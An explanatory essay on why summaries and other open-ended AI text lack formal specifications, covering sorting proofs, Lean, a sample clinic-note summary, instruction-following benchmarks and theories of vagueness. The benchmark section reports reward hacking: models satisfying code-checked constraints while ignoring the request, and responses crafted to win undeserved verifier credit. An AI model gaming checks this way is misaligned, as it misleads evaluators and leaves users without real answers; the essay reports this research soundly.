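# Why open-ended AI text has no formal specification, and how much of it can be checked

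## What is a formal specification, and what would one for a summary have to say?

A formal specification is a statement, in a language with exact rules, of which outputs are correct for which inputs. Programmers use specifications to prove that software does what it should. Mathematicians who check proofs by computer need them too, because a computer can check a proof only after someone has stated the claim exactly. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind AI chatbots, now produce a great deal of code and mathematics that people can check in this way. They also produce summaries, essays, explanations and advice, for which nobody has a comparable specification. Researchers have only partial specifications for these texts, each of which fixes some properties and leaves the others unstated.

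### Sorting a list

Take a program that puts lists of numbers in ascending order. Given 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 it should return 1, 1, 3, 4, 5. *Sort*, a chapter of an online textbook on proving algorithms correct, gives the condition in two parts. Writing f for the program and L for a list:

*for every L, f(L) is in order, and f(L) is a rearrangement of L.*

"In order" has an exact definition here. A list is in order if no number in it is greater than the number right after it, so an empty list or a list with one number is always in order.

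Only the second part of the condition, that the output must be a rearrangement of the input, ties the output to the input. Without it, a program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list would count as a correct sorting program, since an empty list is in order. So would a program that always returns 1, 2, 3.

A short program can test one output at a time against this condition. It compares each number with its neighbour and checks that every number occurs as often as it did in the input. Such a program is a trusted checker if people can accept its verdict without trusting whatever produced the list. The producer can also send a certificate, which is evidence that the checker can test mechanically. For example, a sorting program might attach to each number its position in the input, and the checker would confirm that the numbers match and that every position occurs exactly once.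 The checker will reject a wrong list however large, buggy or malicious the sorting program is.

A more ambitious use is to prove once that the program is right for every possible list. The certificate is then a formal proof, and the checker is the kernel (the core) of a proof-checking system such as Lean. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, writes that a kernel needs only a few thousand lines of code, so people can audit all of it (*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026)). Kernels can still contain mistakes. The release note *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports a fix for a bug that let a malicious program make Lean accept a proof of any statement, including false ones.

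Necula and Lee built an early system of this sort, which they called proof-carrying code (*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, 1996). An operating system publishes a safety policy, for instance a formal statement of which parts of memory a guest program may read and write. The program's supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys the policy. In their experiments with packet filters (small programs that select network messages), checking the proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filter then ran with no further checks. The policy is only a partial specification, because a filter that selected the wrong messages could still carry a valid proof of safety.

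In a recent experiment that de Moura describes, the AI model Claude translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that compressing and then decompressing any file under about a gigabyte gives back the original. The theorem would also hold for two programs that left every file unchanged, so it doesn't guarantee that the library makes files smaller.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

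This kind of checking is already used on AI-written mathematics. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, and about 45% came with Lean code. When such code compiles and passes the usual tests, nobody needs to trust the model that wrote it, but someone still needs to read the statement that the code proves.

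Xena illustrates this with a mistake in stating Fermat's Last Theorem. Suppose someone writes in Lean that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and the statement is false. This mistake makes the claim too strong, and people notice it because every attempted proof fails. A mistake that makes a claim too weak, like forgetting the rearrangement clause, is harder to notice because the proof still succeeds.

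Something close to the weak case occurs in OpenAI's collection. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. One paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from partway through the paper. The formal statement can also be hard to read. For a recent computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the relevant definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and the blog's author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully.

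All the same, a mathematician has a statement to read. Someone who asks for a summary usually has nothing of the kind.

### A clinic note and its summary

Here is an invented clinic note, with a summary such as an LLM might write.

> Source: "Ms A, 71, takes warfarin for atrial fibrillation. She has had two nosebleeds this month. On Tuesday her INR was 3.8; her target range is 2 to 3. She was told to skip one dose and to have a retest on Friday."
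>
> Summary: "Ms A's INR was slightly high on Tuesday (3.8). She skipped one warfarin dose. She will be retested on Friday."

Warfarin slows blood clotting, and doctors prescribe it to prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A blood test called the INR (international normalized ratio) measures how slowly blood clots. A higher INR means slower clotting and a greater risk of bleeding.

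We can't use the sorting condition or the zlib condition to check whether the summary is correct. A rearrangement of the whole note would not be a summary, and the note can't be reconstructed from a summary because a summary is meant to leave some of it out.

A simple first attempt is to require that every number and weekday in the summary also occur in the note. A program can check this, and the summary passes because 3.8, Tuesday and Friday are all in the note. But the false sentence "Ms A's INR was 3.8 on Friday" passes too.

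A stronger condition is that every sentence of the summary must be true if the note is true. This relation is called entailment, written D ⊨ s for a text D and a sentence s. The condition rules out the wrong Friday. The actual summary also fails it, because the clinician wrote only that Ms A was told to skip a dose, and she may have forgotten. Strictly, the retest has the same problem, although plenty of readers would accept "she will be retested" as an ordinary way to report an appointment. "Slightly high" is worse, because the reading is 0.8 above a range that is only 1 wide, and nothing in the note settles whether that is slight. The condition is easy to state, but no procedure applies it to every English sentence. An empty summary also satisfies it, since it has no sentence that could fail, which is the same problem as with the empty list.

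What the condition lacks is a counterpart to the rearrangement clause, something like "include everything in the note that matters". Now the empty summary fails. Does the real one? It leaves out the nosebleeds. To a doctor adjusting the warfarin dose, bleeding in a patient whose INR is above range may be the most important fact in the note. To a receptionist booking Friday's blood test it is clutter. "Matters" therefore has to mention a reader and a purpose, and a fuller attempt would run as follows. A summary S of a note D is correct for a reader r with a purpose p if:

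1. S is at most k words long;
2. D ⊨ s for every sentence s in S;
3. S includes every fact in D that r needs for p.

Only the length limit is a formal specification, though the other clauses are written to look like one. There is still no general procedure for checking the entailment clause, and most of the difficulty lies in defining "needs" in the last clause. The clauses can also conflict, because no summary satisfies them all when k is small enough. The sorting condition, by contrast, allows exactly one correct output for every list.

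One could replace "needs" with a list of what the summary must tell the doctor: the INR, the target range, the nosebleeds, the skipped-dose instruction, and the retest. Such a list is called a rubric, and a grader could check a summary against it item by item. But this one only works for Ms A's note. A note about a broken wrist would need a new list, and to write it somebody would have to read that note and decide what was important, which is most of the work of summarizing.

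### Three ways for a specification to be missing

These attempts break down for different reasons, and it is worth keeping the reasons apart because they call for different remedies.

People sometimes disagree about what condition a summary should meet. For example, a summary might add that Ms A faces a raised risk of bleeding, which is not stated in the note. One clinician might think this the most useful thing a summary could include, while another might delete it as unsupported. Somebody has to choose between them, and better software will not settle the question.

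In other cases, people agree on a condition in words but have no procedure for deciding whether a summary meets it. For example, few would object to the rule that a summary should contain only what the note supports, but the rule is hard to apply mechanically to "she skipped one warfarin dose" and every other sentence a summary might contain. Better tools can help, even if they never cover every case.

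Or the condition may depend on the reader and the purpose, as with the nosebleeds. Supplying the missing information fixes this, if the reader can state it. A single phrase can have all of these problems at once. Clinicians may disagree about what counts as "slightly high", no program decides whether it applies, and a patient may need different wording than a haematologist would.

### Who checks the output?

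Software testers faced a version of this difficulty long before LLMs. For a given input, they have to distinguish a program's correct behaviour from behaviour that may be incorrect. Barr, Harman and colleagues call this the test oracle problem in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, where an oracle is whatever makes that distinction. In 1982, Elaine Weyuker's "On Testing Non-Testable Programs" drew attention to programs that have no oracle, or for which working out the right answer is possible in theory but too difficult in practice. People write some of these programs precisely because they do not know the answer.

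Barr and colleagues note that without an automated oracle, a human has to decide whether the output is correct. The two-part condition is the oracle for the sorting program. For the clinic summary, the oracle is a clinician who reads both the summary and the note, and who then has little use for the summary.

*Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a statement specification, which describes what a task should accomplish, from a solution specification, which describes how someone can verify the result. For "solve x³ − x = 0", the equation provides both, since anyone can substitute a proposed answer and see whether the result is zero. Substitution doesn't show that every solution has been found, though. Someone who reports x = 1 but misses 0 and −1 still passes, so completeness needs a separate argument. "Which is the longest river in the world?" has a clear statement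 specification but no solution specification, because a person who needs to ask may not know that "Mississippi" is wrong. "Summarize this note" falls short on both, since it doesn't say what the summary is for or how to tell whether it succeeded.

### Unfinished engineering, or a limit of principle?

Stoica and colleagues regard much of the gap as work that engineers have not yet done. They grant that most prompts are ambiguous, but argue that "in many cases this ambiguity is not fundamental". A system asked how long it takes to get from Venice to Paris can ask which Venice, which Paris and what means of travel, or it can state its assumptions in the answer. They propose three verification methods borrowed from software: conditions that an output must meet, checks on each step, and proofs attached to outputs where a formal statement exists. De Moura is similarly hopeful about programs. He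 expects specification to become the core of engineering as AI takes over coding. As a shortcut, he suggests writing a slow program that is obviously correct and having the AI prove that its fast one is equivalent. He also concedes that the question of who decides what "correct" means is not purely technical.

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes Astrogator, a verification system limited to Ansible, a language for configuring computers. The user's request becomes a formal query in wording close to English, the user confirms that the query matches the intention, and a verifier checks the generated program against it. On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified correct programs in 83% of cases and identified incorrect ones in 92%. The paper models the user's intention as a set of acceptable programs, and nobody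 can test directly whether a program belongs to that set. The query normally admits more programs than the user would accept, so a program can satisfy it without being what the user wanted. For example, a request to create a file at some path leaves out the file's contents and owner.

Doshi-Velez and Glassman, in *Contextual Evaluation of AI*, argue that for tasks like summarization, the user's context and goals may determine much of what counts as correct. One reader of a patient's history is looking for chronic conditions, while another wants to know whether a new treatment could cause harm. Users may not fully understand their goal at the start, and it can change as they read. So only the person using a summary, at the time of use, can fully tell which omitted details it should have kept. Rug, Böhmer and Pfattheicher (2025), in *From Logic to Language*, make a related argument about scoring.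 A sorted list is either right or wrong, but an email to staff about a possible merger can be more or less clear, reassuring and professional, and a draft that improves in one of these ways may get worse in another. They doubt that any draft could get full marks from every reader.

Nobody can prove that a specification captures what people had in mind. *Sort* quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." As a general argument against specifying summaries, this is weaker than it looks, because it also applies to sorting, where it does little harm. People only have to formalize sorting once. They can examine the two short clauses until they are satisfied, and the result then works for every list. With summaries, somebody has to go from informal to formal again for each new kind of note, reader and purpose.

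The argument from changing goals is harder for the engineers to answer, because clarifying questions work only if the user knows the answers. Doshi-Velez and Glassman support it with examples, not an experiment. But Stoica and colleagues accept it in one case. They call a request for a poem about a white horse in Shakespeare's style inherently ambiguous, since the user may not know what a good one looks like before seeing it. The two camps therefore differ mainly over how many everyday requests are like the request for the poem. The request from Ms A's doctor falls somewhere in between. The doctor can say in advance that the summary should include any bleeding, but cannot list every unexpected fact in a note that would change the decision.

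## Which properties of a text can a program check exactly?

In the attempted specification of a summary, a program could check only the clause about length. Ordinary code can also check many other properties of a text, without judgment and with the same result every time. In the table, T is the text, S is its source, and each test is a predicate, a function that returns true or false.

| Property | Test | What a pass proves |
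|---|---|---|
| Length | words(T) ≤ k | T has at most k words, as the program counts words |
| Format | T parses as JSON (a standard format for structured data) and has every field that a schema requires | Software can read the fields, whose values may be wrong |
| Required and forbidden words | Every word on one list occurs in T, and no word on another list does | Those strings are present or absent |
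| Verbatim quotation | Every string in quotation marks in T also occurs in S | S contains those words in that order |
| Figures | Every numeral in T also occurs in S | T has no new numerals |
| Arithmetic | Both sides of every equation in T have the same value | The sums are right, whatever the numbers stand for |
| Citations | Every reference in T matches a record in a catalogue | The catalogue lists such a document, which may not support the claim |

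These tests are exact only after someone has settled the details, such as whether "follow-up" counts as one word or two. The citation test also depends on the catalogue, and catalogues have gaps, so a missing record doesn't prove that a document is invented. The arithmetic test covers "3.8 − 3 = 0.8" but not "her reading was 0.8 above the range", because the program would first have to find the calculation in the sentence.

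None of the tests can check how the text was produced. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) points out that a word counter can determine whether a model wrote fewer than 400 words, but the output doesn't show whether the model followed an instruction to read each file individually.

### Right figures, wrong sentence

A test of this kind has already let through a wrong date for Ms A's INR reading. It also passes "Her target INR is 3.8", although 3.8 was the reading and the target range is 2 to 3. A doctor who believed that sentence might leave her dose unchanged. "She has had 3 nosebleeds" passes too, because 3 appears in the target range. But the test rejects the true sentence "Her INR was 0.8 above the range", because 0.8 isn't in the note. The test is still worth running because it would catch an invented reading of 4.6.

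Quotation matching has the same weakness. If a note tells Ms A to skip one dose, the sentence 'Ms A was told never to "skip one dose"' passes the check because it quotes the note word for word, even though it reverses the instruction.

A program can check more if the numbers are labeled. If the clinic's database has separate fields for the reading and the target range, and the summary is a form with the same fields, code can compare the fields one by one and will reject 3.8 as a target. This works because someone has already recorded what each number means, which the reader of a prose summary has to work out from the sentence.

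### A useless summary that passes every test

Suppose the clinic requires a summary of exactly four sentences and at most 40 words. It must contain "INR", "warfarin" and "Friday", must not contain "normal", and must pass the quotation, figure, arithmetic and citation tests. This text qualifies:

A program can check exactly whether a note contains the terms "warfarin", "INR" and "Friday", or the phrase "She was told to". It can also check arithmetic in the text, such as 2 + 3 − 3 = 2. Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* discusses programs whose correct output is impossible or impractical to determine.

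Nothing in it is false, and the cited paper exists. But the doctor learns neither the reading nor what Ms A was told to do. If the clinic added "nosebleeds" to the required words, the first sentence could mention nosebleeds without indicating that she had any. More tests of this kind reduce the number of permitted strings but barely constrain their meaning.

### How well do models follow checkable instructions?

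Researchers use such tests to measure how precisely LLMs follow instructions. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, an influential early benchmark. IFEval covers 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas, and each of its 541 prompts contains at least one. It excludes instructions like "write with a funny tone" because the standard for them is unclear.

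Even here, some cases were borderline. One instruction was to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". A model might put the last five words in bold, and the asterisks that mark bold type would break an exact match. Zhou and colleagues therefore also reported a looser score, which accepts a response if any of eight versions of it passes, including versions with the asterisks, the first line or the last line removed. This score can wrongly accept some responses, such as one that exceeds a word limit until its first line is removed. GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts on the strict score and 79.3% on the loose one.

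Newer models score close to 100% on IFEval, partly because they have become good at its 25 specific types of instruction. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor, IFBench, with 58 new types, including one that requires every Nth word to be in French. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on it. Grok 4.3 (Medium) now has the highest score, 83.3%, in the independent test results on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page.

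Following several instructions at once is harder. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spread one to three IFBench constraints over a conversation of four to ten user turns and checked whether the final response met all of them. The best of the 14 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of tasks, though the newest models weren't included. On average, models passed 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three, so each extra constraint cut the pass rate by about two-fifths. Conversation length made no detectable difference. Models satisfied 90.6% of instructions about matters like tone or audience, most of which LLM judges graded, but only 37.5% of the constraints that code checked.

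Xu and colleagues also matched numbers and quotations when they built ComplexIF. An LLM rewrote each constraint as something a user might say, and a program discarded the rewrite if it lost any number or quoted phrase. A rewrite that changed "at least 400 words" to "at most 400 words" would pass because it keeps the number, so this check doesn't establish their conclusion that every surviving turn "states exactly what the verifier checks". Another filter probably removed most such mistakes, since the researchers kept a task only if a strong model met every original constraint in at least one of eight attempts.

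### Models that satisfy the checks and ignore the question

Real models also produce text like the useless summary above. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) used code to check whether IFBench responses met their constraints, and had three LLM judges rate from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the request. On one request, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a substantive explanation, which the judges rated 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its entire response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which received full credit from the code and 2.00 from the judges. Across the models they tested, those that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers.

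Training on the checks can make this worse. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Yoon and colleagues trained small models in five configurations, with the code checks as the reward. On average, constraint satisfaction rose from 27% to 45%, while the quality rating fell from 4.5 to 3.0. For one model, Qwen3-1.7B, the average response shrank from 485 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 152. In a more extreme example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices and required at least 972 words, including keywords such as "shoulder" and "interview". The trained model printed the keywords in bold over and over.

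Both groups tried adding a reward for the answer itself. Pyatkin and colleagues used a separate model that scores general quality. This recovered most of the lost quality on a chat benchmark but erased much of the gain on IFBench. Yoon and colleagues gave a bonus to responses that, given the request without its constraints, were about as probable as the model's own answers before training. Constraint satisfaction then rose to only 35%, but quality stayed at 4.6. Both rewards are statistical stand-ins for an exact check of whether the response answers the question. Yoon and colleagues had to cap theirs because rewarding probability directly led a model to repeat itself.

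### Sorting criteria into code and judgment

Code can check some requirements and not others, so a natural step is to choose how to check each one separately. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that answer questions about images. Each question has its own rubric, and each criterion has a tag that either names a small program, called a verifier, or is empty. If the tag is empty, an LLM judge scores the criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. There are verifiers for text, mathematical expressions, times, lists and positions in an image. For example, the verifier for expressions accepts 2/3 when the stored answer is 4/6.

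A verifier needs a value to compare, and responses are usually prose, so an LLM first reads the response and extracts the value. The LLM isn't shown the stored answer, which it might otherwise copy. Yu and colleagues also forbid rubrics in which the code would only confirm the LLM's own judgment. For example, a rubric may not ask the LLM whether the response correctly places a man in a red hat to the left of a bicycle and then have code check that the LLM said "true".

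In one of their examples, the question is which component of a power plant uses coal and water to make steam. The response describes "the main heat exchange vessel" at length but never names the boiler. The extractor found no answer, so the verifier gave the response 0, while an LLM judge gave it full credit.

About 61% of the criteria in the scoring model's training data had a verifier. The data came from questions about mathematics, charts and images, many of which have short, definite answers, so there is no reason to expect the same share for essays. For Ms A's summary, someone could store "2 to 3" as the answer to "What target range does the summary give?". If the summary contained "Her target INR is 3.8", an LLM extractor would return 3.8, and the verifier would reject it. This catches the error that figure matching missed, but only because the LLM has worked out what the number refers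 to.

The extractor is therefore a weak point, and combining it with a verifier doesn't produce a trusted checker. On ordinary responses, the extracted values were right 96.3% of the time. On responses designed to win undeserved credit, 21.4% of the checks that used a verifier gave a false pass. Removing the verifiers raised the overall rate of false passes on these responses from 18.0% to 21.2%, so their exact comparison helped a little.

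*VerIF* (2025) reports an experiment on how much code checks and LLM checks each contribute to training. Training without the code checks lowered a model's score by 8 points on IFEval but did not lower it on CFBench, which uses broader checklists. Training without the LLM checks lowered it by 10 points on IFEval and 13 on CFBench.

### Proving something about texts not yet written

All of these tests apply to a finished text. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) instead calculates how likely a model is to produce a text with a given property. It uses model checking, which explores the states a system can reach and checks whether a formal property holds.

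An LLM writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The user chooses an opening, such as "The player won because", and the method builds a tree of continuations. At each step it keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold α, or until it has k of them. It sends all other tokens to a dead end and stops after L tokens. A function M then gives each string in the tree a whole number, for instance the count of male terms minus the count of female ones. In probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), P(F gender > 0) is the probability of eventually reaching a string whose score is above zero, where F stands for "eventually".

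With α = 0.8, k = 15 and L = 5, the answer for the model Mistral-7B was 3.65% for male terms and 0.30% for female ones. These figures are exact for the tree, but the tree omits much of the probability. If each step keeps 80%, five steps keep 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the limit of 15 tokens can reduce that further. So 3.65% is a lower bound on the chance that Mistral-7B scores above zero within five tokens of this one opening, and a result of zero would not prove that the chance is zero.

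The property also depends only on the score M. If M counts gendered words, "The player won because he trained harder" scores as male, whether or not anyone would call the sentence biased. Two of the models, BERT and Gemma-7B, got a perfect zero for both genders, but Gross and colleagues report that neither produced useful output from that opening.

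## Do ordinary sentences have exact truth conditions?

A program can check "Ms A's INR was above 3" by comparing two numbers, but to check "Ms A's INR was slightly high", it needs someone to specify which readings count as slightly high. A sentence's truth conditions are the circumstances in which it would be true, and philosophers disagree about whether sentences with vague words have exact ones. The difficulty here is mostly with "slightly", because Ms A's target range stops at 3 and any reading above that is high.

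### From 3.1 to 9.0 in small steps

Suppose the clinic records INR to one decimal place, and consider this argument:

1. A reading of 3.1 is slightly high.
2. If a reading of 3.1 is slightly high, so is a reading of 3.2.
3. If a reading of 3.2 is slightly high, so is a reading of 3.3.

The premises continue up to number 60, "If a reading of 8.9 is slightly high, so is a reading of 9.0". It follows that a reading of 9.0 is slightly high, which is false, since someone with an INR of 9 is at serious risk of bleeding. Yet the first premise is true, and each of the others looks true because a tenth of a point seems too little to matter. The argument uses only one rule of logic, modus ponens, which takes us from "p" and "if p then q" to "q".

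This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces it to Eubulides in the fourth century BC, who asked how many grains make a heap. The obvious response is that not all the "if" premises are true. But in classical logic, where every sentence is either true or false, this means that some reading is slightly high while the reading a tenth above it is not. Hardly anyone who uses the phrase thinks it has such a cut-off.

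### A cut-off that nobody can find

Defenders of the epistemic view hold that "slightly high" applies to readings up to an exact cut-off c, and that vagueness is our ignorance of c. Timothy Williamson (1997) states the central claim in *Précis of "Vagueness"* that a borderline statement is true or false, but we cannot know which. On this view, "3.8 is slightly high" is true if 3.8 is no greater than c and false otherwise, even if 3.8 is a borderline case.

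The compound sentence "3.8 is slightly high or it is not slightly high" is true whatever the value of c. If c is 4.0, the first half is true, and if c is 3.5, the second half is. The sorites fails because the premise linking two values on opposite sides of c is false.

Williamson explains our ignorance by how people use words. In his *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, he imagines speakers using "bald" very slightly differently, so that it expresses a slightly stricter standard, "bald*", without their noticing the difference. Similarly, suppose c is 3.8 but would have been 3.7 if clinicians had used "slightly high" a little more strictly. A clinician who calls 3.8 slightly high is then right, but could so easily have been wrong that they don't know it.

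The main objection is that nothing seems to put the cut-off at one reading rather than the next. Nobody chose c, and clinicians' habits don't appear to single it out. Williamson replies that use does determine meaning, but in a way too complicated for anyone to work out, and that nobody can calculate meanings from use under rival theories either. When use supports a sentence and its negation equally, he counts the sentence as false, because a sentence is false if nothing makes it true. This is awkward when clinicians are equally unsure whether to call 3.8 "slightly high" or "markedly high", because both descriptions then seem to be false, even in a clinic that uses one or the other for every reading above range.

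A checker would need to be given c. So on the epistemic view an exact specification of "slightly high" exists, but nobody can write it down.

### True wherever the line is drawn

In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), Kit Fine treats vagueness as a gap in meaning. A vague word has many admissible precisifications, which are ways of making it exact without changing its clear cases. On his theory, supervaluationism, a sentence is true if it is true on every complete admissible precisification, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

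Suppose the admissible cut-offs for "slightly high" are 3.3, 3.4 and so on up to 4.2, where the cut-off is the last reading that counts. The calculation for 3.8 is then:

| Cut-off | "3.8 is slightly high" | "3.8 is not slightly high" | One or the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 3.7 | False | True | True |
| 3.8 to 4.2 | True | False | True |
| Result | Neither | Neither | True |

The method also accounts for relations between vague words. Fine's example is a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are each neither true nor false, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because no way of sharpening the two words makes both apply. If the blob is also borderline small, "the blob is pink and small" is neither true nor false, because both words apply under some ways of sharpening them but not others.

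For the same reason, it is false that all the "if" premises in the sorites are true. Every admissible cut-off makes one of them false, though not always the same one. Fine must therefore say that there is a last slightly high reading, but that no particular reading is definitely the last. Critics find it hard to see how "there is a last one" can be true when no instance of it is true.

Fine compares this with ambiguity. Suppose John went to a river bank and not to a bank that holds money. "John went to the bank or he did not" is true on both meanings of "bank", although neither half is true on both. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because we normally ask someone which bank they mean before deciding whether the sentence is true. Rosanna Keefe, another supervaluationist, accepts the odd results because she thinks the theory does better overall than its rivals. Fine has since moved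 from supervaluationism to an account on which vagueness belongs to a whole range of cases and not to any single case.

To apply supervaluationism, a checker needs the set of admissible cut-offs and the relations between words, such as the rule that nothing is both pink and red all over. Given these, the rest can be exact. A Lean formalization, documented as *Fine (1975): Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, represents precisifications as numerical thresholds and includes proofs about the sorites and the pink and red blob. But Lean can't determine which thresholds are admissible for "slightly high".

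### Half true

Degree theorists replace the choice between true and false with a scale from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). Suppose the truth value of "this reading is slightly high" falls evenly from 1 for a reading of 3.3 to 0 for a reading of 4.3. Then the sentence has a truth value of 0.5 for a reading of 3.8.

Under the usual rules, the value of "not A" is 1 minus the value of A, the value of "A or B" is the higher of the values of A and B, and the value of "A and B" is the lower. So "3.8 is slightly high or it is not slightly high" has a value of max(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5. In the sorites, a common rule gives "if A then B" a value of 1 minus the truth lost from A to B, so each premise between 3.3 and 4.3 has a value of 0.9. This is an attractive explanation of why the argument is persuasive, since every premise is at least nearly true and the small losses add up.

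The rules also give a value of 0.5 to "3.8 is slightly high and it is not slightly high", which is worse because that sentence is a contradiction. Fine's blob shows that the problem comes from using only the numbers. If "pink" and "red" each have a value of 0.5, the rules must give "pink and red" the same value as "pink and pink", yet the first is plainly false and the second is not. Dorothy Edgington replies by making degrees of truth behave more like probabilities, so that the value of a compound also depends on how its parts are related. "Slightly high or not slightly high" then has a value of 1, and the contradiction has a value of 0. Her change doesn't explain where the numbers come from, or why "3.8 is slightly high" should have a value of 0.5 and not 0.48.

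A checker would need those numbers, the rules for combining them, and a pass mark. With a pass mark of 0.6, it would accept "slightly high" for a reading of 3.7 and reject it for 3.8, which brings back a sharp cut-off.

### Why not add a "borderline" verdict?

The same problem seems to arise if the program can answer "true", "false" or "borderline" and passes the borderline cases to a clinician. With the cut-offs used above, it would answer "true" for 3.3 and "borderline" for 3.4. But a tenth of a point seems no more able to turn a clear case into a borderline one than to turn a slight excess into a serious one. The sorites can be repeated with "clearly slightly high" in place of "slightly high".

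Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, meaning that some cases are borderline cases of being borderline. Fine represents it with an operator D, meaning "definitely". A sentence A is indefinite when neither DA nor D(not A) is true, and it can be indefinite whether A is indefinite. To allow for this, he replaces the set of admissible cut-offs with a set of such sets, then a set of sets of sets, and he finds no natural place to stop. Adding a fourth or fifth verdict doesn't help, because each new verdict needs its own boundaries.

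Some philosophers think the problem is an illusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, Crispin Wright holds that there are no definite borderline cases, and Diana Raffman holds that nobody is ever obliged to call a case borderline. In Raffman's theory, competent speakers may stop applying a vague word at any of several places, and each choice is arbitrary. Going down a list of ballerinas' ages, one speaker might stop using "old" at 33 and another at 32, and neither would be mistaken. If she is right, some disagreement between people who label texts is legitimate variation, and a checker that rejected "slightly high" at 3.8 would be treating a permissible choice as an error.

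A clinic could still define "slightly high" as 3.1 to 3.5, and a program could then check every use exactly. A program with three verdicts could also be useful if the clinic set its boundaries. But those boundaries would be the clinic's choice, not facts about English. A doctor who knows the definition would learn something exact from the summary, while Ms A, reading it at home, would understand the phrase in its ordinary sense. The clinic would also need to define "recent", "frail", "heavy bleeding" and many other expressions.

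### The same words in another context

Besides vagueness, another obstacle is that a sentence's truth can depend on when it is written. Suppose a clinician writes "Her INR was 3.8 today" on Tuesday, and a summary produced on Friday repeats the sentence word for word. The copied sentence would pass an exact quotation check but be false.

Words like "today", "I" and "here" are indexicals, which refer to different things depending on who uses them, where and when. David Kaplan's *Demonstratives* (1989) separates two levels of meaning. The character of a sentence is a rule that takes a context and returns a content, which is what the speaker says in that context and can be true or false. "I am hungry" has the same character whoever says it. When Jones says it, the content is that Jones is hungry. If Smith replies to Jones "you are hungry", the character is different but the content is the same.

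The logician Richard Montague had already used a similar example in *Universal grammar* (1970) to show that entailment can hold between utterances as well as between sentences. He represents a context as a pair, the speaker and the person addressed. "I am hungry" in the context (Jones, Smith) entails "thou art hungry" in the context (Smith, Jones), though the first sentence doesn't entail the second when both are used in the same context. A checker can therefore handle indexicals as long as it receives the date, the place and the people involved.

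Adjectives such as "tall" and "high" depend on a standard, which is harder to record. Christopher Kennedy's "Vagueness and Grammar" (2007) analyses them as measurements compared with a threshold. "Bo is tall" is true if Bo's height is enough to stand out in the context. Other adjectives take their standard from the scale itself, so a glass is full at the top of the scale, and a rod is bent if it has any bend at all. An INR of 2.5 is high for a healthy person who takes no warfarin, whose reading would be about 1, but it is on target for Ms A. A checker can be told which comparison applies, but this doesn't remove vagueness, since some people are borderline cases of "tall for an eighteenth-century Frenchman". The comparison class is also only part of the context, which may include purposes, speakers' interests and standards of application (Hyde and Raffman, *Notes to Sorites Paradox*, 2018).

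Words like "every" and "no" usually have an unstated restriction as well. "Ms A took every dose" may mean every dose since her last appointment. In logical notation, with C for the set of doses under discussion:

*for every x, if x is a dose and x is in C, then Ms A took x.*

The sentence may be true if C covers the past week, but one forgotten tablet makes it false if C covers the past year. The checker can't determine from the sentence which C to use.

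### Painted leaves

In all these cases a theorist can say what is missing from the sentence: a date, a threshold or a set of doses. Charles Travis argues that the problem goes further. In an example from his "Pragmatics" (1997), Pia paints the reddish-brown leaves of her Japanese maple green because she thinks leaves should be green. "The leaves are green now," she says, and she is right. Then a botanist phones, looking for green leaves to study their chemistry. Pia says that the leaves on her tree are green and offers them to the botanist, but this time what she says about their color is false.

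The leaves haven't changed between the two remarks, and "green" isn't ambiguous the way "bank" is. The example doesn't depend on a borderline shade either, since the paint could be as green as anyone likes. Travis concludes that what would make the sentence true depends not only on what its words mean but also on what the speaker is using it to do on that occasion.

One reply is that "green" has a hidden setting, such as green on the surface or green by nature, which would account for Pia's two remarks. But Travis can construct a new pair of cases for "green on the surface", for example using leaves with green paint under a layer of dust. If every added setting allows another such pair, no finite list of settings will be enough. His examples don't prove that the list never ends, but nobody has produced a complete one.

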